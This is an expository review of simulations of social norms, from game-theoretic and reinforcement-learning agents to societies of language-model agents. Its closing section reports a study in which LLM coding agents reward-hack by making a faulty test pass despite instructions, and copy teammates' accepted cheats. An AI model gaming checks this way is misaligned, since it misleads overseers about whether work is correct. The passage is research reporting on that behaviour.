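The number k measures how much the agent cares about the norm. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section and the norm "cooperate with those who cooperate". If you defect against a cooperator, you get 5, but your partner gets 0 instead of 3, so the breach costs your partner 3 points. If both of you defect, neither has broken the norm. Your utilities are then:

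| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 - 3k |
| **You defect** | 5 - 3k | 1 |

If k is above 2/3, cooperation is the better reply to cooperation, but defection is still the better reply to defection, so the norm has turned a social dilemma into a coordination game. An agent with k = 1 cooperates only if it thinks there is more than an 80 per cent chance that its partner will. This belief about the partner is the empirical expectation. A modeller can add the normative expectation by setting k to zero for any agent that does not believe others expect it to cooperate.

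A larger k makes agents less wary, because the required chance, (1 + 3k)/(6k - 1), falls towards 50 per cent as k grows, but it never reaches 50 per cent. Mutual defection is therefore risk-dominant however much the agents care about the norm. If they learned and made mistakes as Young's agents do, cooperation could last a long time, but rare mistakes would eventually favour defection.

Bicchieri separates social norms from moral norms, which people follow regardless of what others do. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, doubt that this distinction is useful. One of Bicchieri's main examples is the effort to end female genital cutting, where people on both sides hold strong moral views, so a theory that left out moralised norms would lose one of its most important cases. Ross and Wang suggest that people express different preferences to different groups.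 A mother might oppose the practice among city friends and support it in her home village. In a simulation, k and the agent's expectations would then have to depend on whom the agent is with.

### Agents that recognise norms

In the example above, the researcher wrote "cooperate with those who cooperate" into the formula. People who join a group have to work out its norms, and Rosaria Conte and other researchers have built agents that do the same. *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* (Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013), a chapter that Conte co-wrote, describes an agent design called EMIL-A. Its agents recognise norms, form an internal representation of them and decide whether to act on them. They can treat a punishment both as a loss and as a message that a norm exists.

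Balke and colleagues contrast cognitive agents with game-theoretic agents, which have a few possible moves and learn which one gives the highest payoff. A cognitive agent infers a norm from what it observes, so agents that observe different things may infer different norms. A norm can start in a single agent's mind and become social only if others accept it.

The difference between copying common behaviour and representing norms matters when norms conflict. Theatre audiences normally keep quiet, but if someone collapses, a spectator may shout for a doctor. An agent that copies the most common behaviour would stay silent, since it would have seen thousands of quiet spectators and perhaps never a shouting one. An agent that represents "keep quiet" and "save lives" as separate norms can rank them.

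These richer agents give the modeller many more choices, and so more ways to get a result by accident. Andrighetto and colleagues complain that most simulations since Axelrod's have been almost entirely ad hoc. They also say that the field has no agreed test problems, and that it can be hard to tell which parts of a scenario are essential and which merely suit the mechanism being studied. Both difficulties also apply to EMIL-A.

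Recognising a norm also means guessing why other people behave as they do, and agents can guess wrong. In *Social norms as an interactive process*, Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt (2024) simulated 50 agents divided equally among five groups, from light to heavy drinkers. How much an agent drank depended partly on its own desire and partly on what it thought the norm was. Other agents saw how much it drank and inferred its desire. Agents in some populations assumed that everyone drinks as much as they want to, while those in others correctly assumed that drinkers also conform.

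The agents with the correct theory made more mistakes, except when the pressure to conform was weak. They could not see what others believed the norm to be, so they assumed others shared their own belief, and early misjudgements reinforced themselves. An agent could end up convinced that everyone belonged to one group. The result depends on this assumption, and agents that asked each other what they believed the norm to be might do better.

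### The Emperor's Dilemma

Chen and colleagues' agents misjudge one another, but they do not punish anyone. In *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), Centola, Willer and Macy asked how people could come to enforce a norm that most of them privately reject. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story in which everyone praises an emperor's nonexistent clothes for fear of looking stupid. This fear explains why people comply. To explain why they also pressure others, the model assumes that they worry about looking insincere and criticise deviants to prove that they mean it.

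The simulation places 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A handful are believers, who support the norm and always comply. The rest are disbelievers, who oppose it with a conviction S that varies between 0 and 0.38. Enforcing has a cost K of 0.125, equal to one neighbour in eight. At first all agents act on their private beliefs and nobody enforces anything. The agents then take turns, in random order, to apply these rules:

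1. Measure the pressure: the share of neighbours who enforce the norm, minus the share who enforce deviance.
2. A disbeliever complies if the pressure is greater than S.
3. A disbeliever also enforces the norm if the pressure is greater than S + K. This is false enforcement.
4. An agent that acts on its real belief enforces that belief if its conviction, multiplied by the share of neighbours who act against the belief, is greater than K. Believers have a conviction of 1, so they enforce if at least two of their eight neighbours deviate.

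A disbeliever with a conviction of 0.2 complies when two of its eight neighbours enforce the norm and none enforce deviance, because the pressure to comply is 0.25, which is more than 0.2. With three neighbours enforcing the norm, the pressure rises to 0.375. This is above the 0.325 threshold for enforcing, so the disbeliever starts enforcing the norm too.

When three believers are placed side by side, each is surrounded by deviants and begins to enforce the norm. A disbeliever next to all three feels a pressure of 0.375, which is enough to make about two-thirds of disbelievers enforce it. If this disbeliever does, its other neighbours feel more pressure, and enforcement spreads outwards. Once all the believers' neighbours comply, the believers stop enforcing, but the disbelievers keep the norm going. An observer who counted compliance, or even enforcement, would wrongly conclude that almost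 everyone supported the norm.

Whether this happens depends on who can see whom:

- **Everyone sees everyone.** Five believers among 1,000 agents create a pressure of at most 0.5 per cent, and almost nobody gives in. Believers have to make up about a third of the population to start a cascade. If everyone were already enforcing the norm, though, no agent would stop on its own.
- **Agents see only their neighbours, and the believers are scattered.** Five believers fail here too, because no disbeliever meets enough of them.
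- **Agents see only their neighbours, and the believers live together.** Five are enough to make a cascade almost unavoidable.
- **Some local links become random long-distance links.** Replacing up to 1 per cent of links makes little difference. Beyond that, cascades become rarer and smaller, and above 10 per cent they stop altogether.

The last result is surprising because long-distance links usually help information and disease spread. But false enforcement needs several enforcers around the same agent. On the grid, two agents who are not adjacent can share three neighbours, and random links reduce this overlap. With random links, disbelievers also see more accurately how few people enforced the norm at first. In Galán and colleagues' metanorm networks, triangles of linked agents helped a norm survive. In this model, cascades also spread on grids without triangles, as long as neighbourhoods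 overlapped.

More believers can make the norm weaker. When believers are numerous but scattered, they see plenty of compliance and stop enforcing the norm, so pockets of deviance go unchallenged. The norm collapsed when Centola and colleagues let disbelievers slowly come to believe in what they were enforcing. The converts no longer needed to enforce the norm to prove their sincerity, and they were not committed enough to enforce it out of conviction, so pressure on the remaining disbelievers fell.

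The main result held under several changes to the design. Adding as many fanatical opponents as there were believers did not stop the cascades. When agents decided with some randomness, cascades could start without any believers. However, all of these tests still assumed that people enforce norms to look sincere, and Centola and colleagues knew of no empirical study that clearly favoured one mechanism of influence over another.

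Later experiments bear on that assumption. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) report false enforcement in laboratory experiments where people tasted wine or evaluated an academic text. They argue that people enforce unpopular norms to show that they complied out of conviction. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan question whether enforcing a norm makes someone look more sincere. For the model, it might be enough that people believe it does.

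The assumption that neighbours see only each other's public behaviour is also doubtful, because real neighbours talk to each other. Centola and colleagues cite a study of five vegetarian communities in which local ties gave people a more accurate picture of the norm, because members admitted to their friends that they sometimes ate meat. Close-knit groups may therefore be better protected against unpopular norms than they are in the grid model, at least where friends can safely confide in each other.

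A norm can also survive if people wrongly believe that others would punish a breach. Such a norm is fragile, since one person who breaks it openly and goes unpunished can expose the mistake, like the child who laughs in Andersen's story. In the Emperor's Dilemma, by contrast, the neighbours really would punish the child. Ross and Wang also distinguish people who knowingly hide their views from people who are wrong about what is normal, such as students who overestimate how much other students drink. They expect hidden opposition to break out suddenly once people see how many others share it, and mistaken ideas of what is normal to fade slowly as better information arrives. The speed of a norm's collapse can therefore help to show what sustained it, but only in hindsight.

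## Agents that learn norms from sanctions and example

The disbelievers in the Emperor's Dilemma know from the start what the norm requires and how to enforce it, but a newcomer to a real group may know neither. Some artificial agents learn these things by trial and error, and others by reasoning about the behaviour they observe.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from a numerical reward. At each step an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training repeatedly adjusts the network to make actions that brought more reward than expected more likely. The hard part is often credit assignment, working out which of many earlier actions caused a gain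 or a loss.

When several learners share a world, each one's rewards depend on what the others have learned. In Axelrod's game, an agent inherits a number that sets its vengefulness, and punishing is a single move that always works. A reinforcement learner has to discover that punishing is possible, recognise an offender, get close and aim. Until enough agents can do this, the others have no reason to obey the norm.

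### The poisonous berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this process in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using a small two-dimensional world where coloured berries grow. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, forage for 1,000 steps. They see only the pixels around them and at first act at random. Berries are plentiful, so the agents don't compete for them, but the pink ones are poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent starts to get less reward from every berry it eats. Agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at each other.

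| Event | Agent that acts | Agent it hits | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | | +4 |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | +1 | | +1 |
| Hits an unmarked agent | -20 | -35 | -55 |
| Hits a marked agent | +15 | -35 | -20 |

An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. The mark disappears once one of them punishes the agent. The study compared three sets of rules, with no berry taboo in the first, only the poisonous berry taboo in the second, and both the poisonous berry and one harmless berry taboo in the third.

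With no taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. By the time it took effect, they had eaten many other berries and could not tell which one had poisoned them. A taboo makes the problem much easier because punishment can follow soon after eating the berry. Agents with a taboo first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. After the initial learning, groups with a taboo earned more in total than groups without one, even counting the losses from punishment.

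Adding the pointless taboo improved learning further. At first it led to more violations and more punishment, as expected with twice as many forbidden kinds of berry. Later, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, and spent less time poisoned. They also earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth of the ten periods into which Köster and colleagues divided the training, although the result for the sixth was not significant after correction for ten comparisons. The advantage in earnings had disappeared by the end of training.

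They argue that skill at enforcing one norm carries over to others, while compliance has to be learned separately for each norm. Telling off a colleague who takes your milk is much like telling off one who leaves dirty mugs in the sink, so practice at either helps with both. But learning not to take milk does not teach anyone to wash a mug. A second taboo gives the group more offences to punish, so it becomes good at punishing sooner, and reliable punishment then teaches everyone to avoid the poison.

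To check this, the researchers took agents out of training and put each one in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations trained with only the useful taboo, those that punished more readily early on ate much less poison later (correlation -0.86). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (-0.46) and not statistically significant, perhaps because all of those populations punished a lot early on.

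An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), varied the simulated world. The pointless taboo tended to help more when there were more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but none of these trends was steady. For example, the benefit was greatest with eight agents and smaller with nine or ten.

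The design makes enforcement easier than it is in most human groups. A punisher loses 2 points in Axelrod's game but gains 15 here, so second-order free riding hardly arises. The mark also looks the same for every taboo, which almost guarantees that the skill of punishing carries over from one taboo to the other. The researchers chose the taboos, so the experiment concerns how agents learn to uphold a norm, not where its content comes from.

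People may also learn these skills in a different order. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), children's early enforcement builds on their early compliance. Children find familiar behaviour pleasant and unfamiliar behaviour unsettling, so a child used to the normal way of doing things is friendlier to people who follow it. If so, extra practice at punishing would matter less for a child than for a berry agent.

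### Silly rules as information

Köster and colleagues took the idea that pointless rules might be useful from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which gave a different reason for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if obeying it brings nobody else a direct material benefit. Their main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows and use only dark feathers, though neither practice seems to make the arrows work better. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers faces mockery and does not socialise with the rest of the village. An AI system that learned only what makes an arrow fly would leave out the smoking and break the group's norms.

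In their model, silly rules help people to judge whether their group still enforces its rules:

1. Each of 100 agents is permanently either a punisher or a non-punisher. Nobody knows the share of punishers, but everyone has an estimate.
2. Agents who have stayed in the group meet in random pairs. Punishers pay a small cost, c, to signal that they will punish.
3. The program makes one agent the victim and the other the bystander, and picks either an important rule or a silly one.
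4. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher.
5. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider does not. If the rule is silly, the victim's score stays the same.
6. Agents update their estimates and decide whether to stay. Leaving pays nothing and is permanent.

If we ignore the payoff lost to signalling, staying is worthwhile when more than half of the agents are punishers. Silly interactions are added to the important ones, so if 90 per cent of interactions are silly, an agent sees ten bystanders for every important interaction.

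This extra evidence is less useful when agents are already confident in their estimates. Suppose that 60 per cent are punishers, and that each agent's belief is equivalent to having seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Meeting another non-punisher lowers its estimate only from 60 to 59 per cent, so silly rules provide little new information. Agents still lose c points each time they signal. An agent is the victim in half of important interactions and gains an average of 0.2 points in those, or 0.1 points per important interaction overall. With no silly rules, a punisher benefits from staying as long as c is below 0.1. If 90 per cent of interactions are silly, it has to signal ten times for each important interaction, so c must be below 0.01. In the simulations, when c was 0.02, groups with the most silly rules soon collapsed and those with the fewest kept their members.

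Suppose a rumour has shaken everyone's confidence, so that each agent's belief is equivalent to having seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. The estimated share of punishers is still 60 per cent, but seeing one non-punisher lowers it to 40 per cent, and an unlucky agent may leave a good group. Silly interactions let agents correct such mistakes at little loss. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about three-quarters of the groups with 90 per cent silly interactions survived for the equivalent of 250 important interactions per agent, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. Silly rules also helped when only 40 per cent of agents were punishers. Members were then better off leaving, and those in groups with many silly rules found this out sooner.

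All of this assumes that a bystander who would punish a breach of a silly rule would also punish a breach of an important one. Axelrod made a similar assumption when he used one number for an agent's willingness to punish defectors and its willingness to punish those who let defectors go unpunished. In a group that polices its dress code strictly but ignores violence, newcomers who saw the dress code enforced would wrongly expect violence to be punished too.

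The model is also relevant to what an observer can learn about values from enforcement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system might treat every rule it sees enforced as equally important. This would do no harm until obeying them all became too burdensome, at which point the system would neglect safety rules as readily as dress codes.

### Inferring rules from behaviour

Learning norms by trial and error is slow, and a newcomer who watches others carefully may not need to be punished. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that infer rules from what others do. Their framework extends the Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared world, each has its own rewards, and the next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions. In a norm-augmented Markov game, each agent also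 has beliefs about which rules the others follow, and it receives an internal penalty, rather than punishment from other agents, when it breaks a rule it believes in.

The agents live among apple trees by a river. Dirt in the river makes the apples grow more slowly, and some agents are cleaners. The researchers wrote out 68 possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not picking apples on someone else's land. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

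A learner starts with a low prior for each rule, meaning the probability it gives the rule before it has seen anything. It then works out how likely an observed action would be with and without the rule. To do this, it calculates how much each possible action is worth to the other agent and assumes that better actions are more likely:

probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action)

Suppose that an agent walks past a ripe apple on a neighbour's land, and that taking it would be worth 1.39 more than leaving it. The formula gives an 80 per cent chance that the agent takes the apple if there is no rule against it. If there is a rule and breaking it costs 3.58, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Leaving the apple is therefore 4.5 times as likely with the rule (90 per cent) as without it (20 per cent). By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 4.5 each time it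 sees someone leave an apple. Taking one is only an eighth as likely with the rule as without it, so the learner then divides the odds by eight. Starting from a prior of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19, its belief changes as follows:

| What the learner sees | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One agent leaves the apple | 19% |
| A second leaves it | 52% |
| A third leaves it | 83% |
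| A fourth leaves it | 96% |
| A fifth takes it | 73% |

The learner then plans its own actions. In principle, it subtracts from each action's reward a penalty for every rule the action would break, multiplied by the probability it assigns to that rule. With the numbers above, it would start leaving apples alone after two observations, when the expected penalty (0.52 × 3.58, or about 1.85) exceeds the gain of 1.39. Calculating this for every possible combination of rules would take too long, so the agents use shortcuts. Some obey any rule whose probability passes a threshold. Others draw a set of rules at random according to their beliefs, obey it for ten steps and draw again. Once an obligation is triggered, the agent pursues it as a goal before returning to collecting apples.

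In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. It acquired most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that trial-and-error methods need millions. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since the learner began with a list of candidate rules and a working model of its world. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real. For instance, it often concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty and so it never saw anyone move in those conditions.

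The learner made the opposite mistake about a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner tended to infer that no such duty existed.

The method separates norms from preferences only because the learner assumes it already knows what the others want. It treats an apple left on the tree as evidence of a rule because it assumes everyone likes apples. An observer who assumed that nobody likes ties would wrongly conclude that a colleague who loves them wears one because of a rule.

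Rules could also outlast the agents who first followed them. When new agents regularly replaced old ones, a prohibition on overpicking survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each newcomer had few agents in its own role to watch. In another experiment, three learners that started without any rules came to agree on some. Many of these rules were silly, probably because the agents' internal penalty for breaking a rule does not depend on whether the rule is useful.

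### A definition based on sanctions

The berry agents respond to punishment without representing any rule, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents follow rules that nobody enforces. Whether either group has norms depends on how norms are defined. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines behaviour as normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent, and generic if it holds among strangers, not just within a family or group of friends.

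For a behavior to be normative, the sanctioning that enforces it has to be conventional. Some people in an office may wear ties because they like them, but wearing one is still normative if colleagues frown at open collars because people in offices have always frowned at them.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, use the idea of precedent to test whether an agent is sensitive to convention. If the agent tends to do A in some situation, a researcher replaces its memories of others doing A there with memories of them doing B. The agent is sensitive to convention if it then becomes less likely to do A and more likely to do B. For example, an accountant who frowns at open collars might remember colleagues doing the same. If those memories were changed so that the colleagues frowned at ties, and the accountant then began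 to frown at ties instead, the frown would be conventional. Researchers can run this test on a simulated agent whose memories are stored as text, but not on a person.

The berry taboo probably fails the test. Agents punish marked individuals because the program gives them 15 points for it, and they would presumably keep doing so regardless of what others had done before. The rules in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's world also fail, because they involve no sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding some, which their agents could treat as both an incentive to comply and information about the norm, as EMIL-A's agents do.

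Leibo, who also worked on the berry experiment, and his colleagues now argue against explaining norms by rewards. A modeller has to reduce a complicated situation to a few numbers, and small changes in their order can change the result, as happened in the re-runs of Axelrod's game. Leibo and his colleagues propose instead that a person asks what someone like them does in a situation like this, and completes the pattern much as a language model continues a text. They accept that incentives affect behaviour but think that pattern completion explains the same facts more simply. That is debatable, because a language model replaces a few visible payoffs with billions of learned numbers, and a critic can change a payoff from 35 to 10 far more easily than find out which of those numbers matter.

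### Tests on language models

Completing patterns may not be enough to learn which patterns a group enforces. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests this by placing a language model in a small community with a secret norm. The model joins two established members to discuss difficult exam questions. They share their reasoning with the model only if its message obeys the norm, and otherwise answer "No response." The 48 norms are arbitrary, so the model cannot know them from its training. For example, one requires members to replace "because" with "brimble".

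A newcomer that could look back over its last ten debates mostly failed to pick up the norm, even when it ran on a frontier model such as Claude Sonnet. It did much better with an added component dedicated to adapting its messages to the norm. One version of this component rewrote messages to resemble those of the members, another stated the rule before applying it, and another compared accepted messages with ignored ones. How well they worked varied a good deal with the type of norm and the model.

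The researchers then gave individual members habits that had nothing to do with the norm. Newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm better copied more of them. One newcomer correctly learned to include a certain symbol, but also decided it had to use a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Components that attended to sanctions copied somewhat less.

Copying everything is quite sensible when it has no downside, because it gets the newcomer into the discussion. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer about the limit, and gave the members wasteful habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The models did not become more selective, and nearly all got worse at both the questions and the norm. Both scores fell by more than half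 for Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at learning norms.

The newcomer's messages came from a small model, Gemma-3 4B, so a stronger one might have fitted more into 200 words. But the model's weakness would not explain why the stated rules confused norms with habits. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should determine whether the group would still have punished a message without a particular feature. In this community, a newcomer could test this by dropping one feature at a time and seeing whether the others still replied.

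## Societies of language-model agents

A language model can be given one narrow task in a simulation, such as learning a community's secret norm as a newcomer. Researchers also build whole societies in which every member is a language-model agent. Experiments on these societies can provide good evidence about the AI systems in them but little about people.

### One agent, one step

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford built Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the pioneer of the method. Smallville's agents kept a running record of their experiences, scored memories by importance, and regularly drew conclusions, which they also stored in memory. The town ran for one to seven simulated days.

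Later designs keep most of these parts. Akkil and colleagues, who work at the company Emergence AI, built a town of their own, also called Emergence World. In one run, an agent called Flora proposed a tax on inactive residents. A turn that produces such a proposal goes like this:

1. The program starts a prompt with the persona, the text that tells the language model which person to simulate. Flora is a resource strategist.
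2. It adds what Flora can observe: the time, the weather, where the other residents are, and Flora's own state, such as its energy and its balance of credits, the town's currency.
3. It adds stored memories, summaries of earlier conversations and a list of Flora's relationships. Flora can also search its memory for something specific.
4. The language model receives the whole prompt and picks one action from a list of tools, such as walking somewhere, paying a neighbour or submitting a proposal.
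5. The program checks whether the action is possible. Proposals work only in the town hall, whatever the model has written.
6. If the action is possible, the program updates the shared world. The tax joins the list of proposals, where other agents can read it and vote on it.

The tax passed with Flora's vote and six others. Flora's persona already included calls for taxes and for an economy that punishes inaction, so a reader of the logs could mistake the vote for a new norm emerging.

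Some designs add a step for reflection. In *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), agents plan, act, read a digest of the day's events, and then revise numbers that represent their beliefs about what works and what is good. In three runs with seven followers and a cooperative elder, exploitation and robbery fell by about 65 per cent over 30 days. However, some of the elder's measured influence was built into the design, because the followers started out regarding the elder as an important reference point and had to compare their actions with the elder's in each day's reflection.

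In a rule-based model such as Schelling's, the researcher writes the decision rule, so anyone can work out what a given agent will do. When agents run on a language model, the researcher only describes them and the language model generates their decisions, which lets them argue, bargain or react to events that the researcher did not foresee.

The results also depend on the researcher's choice of model and wording. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added single sentences to agents' personas and compared each simulated world with a matched one that lacked the sentence. In a public goods game, different wordings of the same dislike of inequality moved the outcome in opposite directions. Moving a sentence within the persona could also change its effect.

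A sentence may have the predicted effect for a different reason than the one the researcher had in mind. In a simulation designed to study how cooperation spreads from person to person, Liu and colleagues found that some sentences changed contributions in the first period. The agents had not yet seen what anyone else did, so imitation could not have caused the change.

### The naming game with language models

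In the computer version of the naming game that Centola and colleagues used, an agent says whichever name appears most often in its memory. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) left that choice to a language model in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Most of their populations had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The program repeatedly drew two agents at random and gave each a list of letters and a record of its last five encounters. Both agents gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 otherwise. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a wider population, so agents had no incentive to make the whole group agree.

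Even so, with ten letters to choose from, populations built on three of the four models reached a shared convention by round 15. Those built on the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents and populations that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others. When the whole alphabet was available, agents with an empty memory overwhelmingly picked A, so their populations settled on it. When only Q and M were available, agents with an empty memory chose them about equally often, yet most populations settled on M. The table also shows what happened when Flint Ashery and colleagues started a population in full agreement on one letter and made some agents always play the other.

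| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that settled on M | Committed share needed to overturn M | Committed share needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

Llama 3 agents leaned towards Q at first, but all their populations settled on M, so a slight initial preference does not explain this collective bias. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

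Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the way agents respond to failure. An agent nearly always repeats a letter that has just matched, and nearly always switches after a first mismatch. After two mismatches in a row, it switches to M 85 per cent of the time if its partner has just played M, but to Q only 45 per cent of the time if its partner has just played Q. By the third encounter, 56 per cent of choices are M, and matches on M then reinforce its lead.

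These agents are therefore unbiased only in their first choices. Each one already prefers M after certain histories. A developer could detect this preference by testing a single agent with those histories in its memory, but not by testing it with an empty memory.

The results for committed minorities vary widely between models. Claude's 21 per cent is close to the threshold of about 25 per cent in Centola and colleagues' human groups. But Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any opposition, and Llama 2 populations kept M until two-thirds of agents were committed to Q. Whether such a society resembles a human one therefore depends on which model the researcher chooses. Flint Ashery and colleagues do not treat their agents as proxies for people, and their results are more directly useful to someone who runs a group of AI agents. In Llama 3, a single committed agent among 48 was enough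 to overturn a convention, although they ran that test only three times.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a follow-up from the same research group, reports that interaction can amplify a model's bias, create a new one or override the original, and that these effects do not change steadily with group size. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a majority influences an agent and how strongly the agent favours one opinion on its own. Between 20 and 500 agents, the majority's influence tended to hold steady or grow, while the agent's own preference tended to weaken. A test on a small group may therefore underestimate conformity in a large one.

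### Do the models recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggested that the agents' conventions may simply reproduce published findings, since the models' training data probably include research on coordination games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what a player should do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that players should repeat a successful move. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

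They also objected to a rule in the simulation's code that makes two agents discard their other collected names when they match, which makes another match on the same name more likely. On this view, the code itself produces some of the convergence.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli accept that contaminated training data are a problem for this kind of research. When they informally asked models about another standard experiment, the ultimatum game, most answered that they based their choices on the existing literature. But every model they asked about the naming game assumed that it faced a single opponent. Two players do best to stick with the first name that works, but if everyone in a population did so, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree.

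They add that if the agents were reciting a known ending, they should have kept an established name when a minority opposed it, but they gave it up. The rule about discarding names treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why M beats Q.

The reply is convincing about the preference for M, which no textbook could have described, but less convincing about agreement itself. The agents may have learned from the literature to repeat what works and switch after a failure, and this habit could account for much of the agreement. Asking models what they recognise does not settle the question, because a model can describe a game without using that knowledge when it plays.

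Language-model agents may coordinate because their training data included descriptions of coordination. This matters a great deal for claims about people, because a match between a simulation and published human results may show only that the results were in the training data. It matters less for claims about AI systems, since the agents still coordinate, at least in situations similar to those in their training data.

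The same doubt applies to less artificial settings. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, He, Wallis and colleagues (2024) found that communities in a simulated social network of 33,299 chatbots formed around shared languages and similar posts. They suggest that artificial societies could help researchers simulate human groups. The result matches people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, but that tendency is among the best-known findings in social science. Barrie and Törnberg suggest trying a completely new game, though researchers would then need to show that people play it the way the models do.

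### How cheating spreads

The letters in the naming game are interchangeable, and no instruction favours either one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents would follow each other in breaking an explicit rule. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design, sample size and predictions in advance.

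Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no teammate's code to copy, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a statement in the team instructions that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Lone agents who saw this statement cheated in 30 of 68 cases, whereas team agents who did not see it cheated in only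 4 of 68.

Copying took over in later rounds. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then varied what the agents saw:

- **The label.** When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.
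- **A warning.** A teammate's chat message pointing out the faulty test worked well if the cheat had no label, and only 20 per cent of agents then cheated. If the cheat was already marked as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the warning.
- **A new problem.** Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70 per cent of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

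The accepted cheat may work as permission, as a demonstration, or both. The code was identical whether it was labeled accepted or rejected, so the label's effect suggests permission. But every honest solution failed the test, so agents could also learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass it. That would explain why so many copied rejected cheats.

Vaid describes the accepted cheat as a group norm. The agents pass something like Leibo and colleagues' test of sensitivity to convention, because their behaviour changes when the record changes. However, the approval came from an automatic check or a reviewer, and the agents did not punish each other for being honest. The results are strong evidence that the agents imitate and respond to a grader's approval, but weaker evidence that they enforce a norm among themselves.

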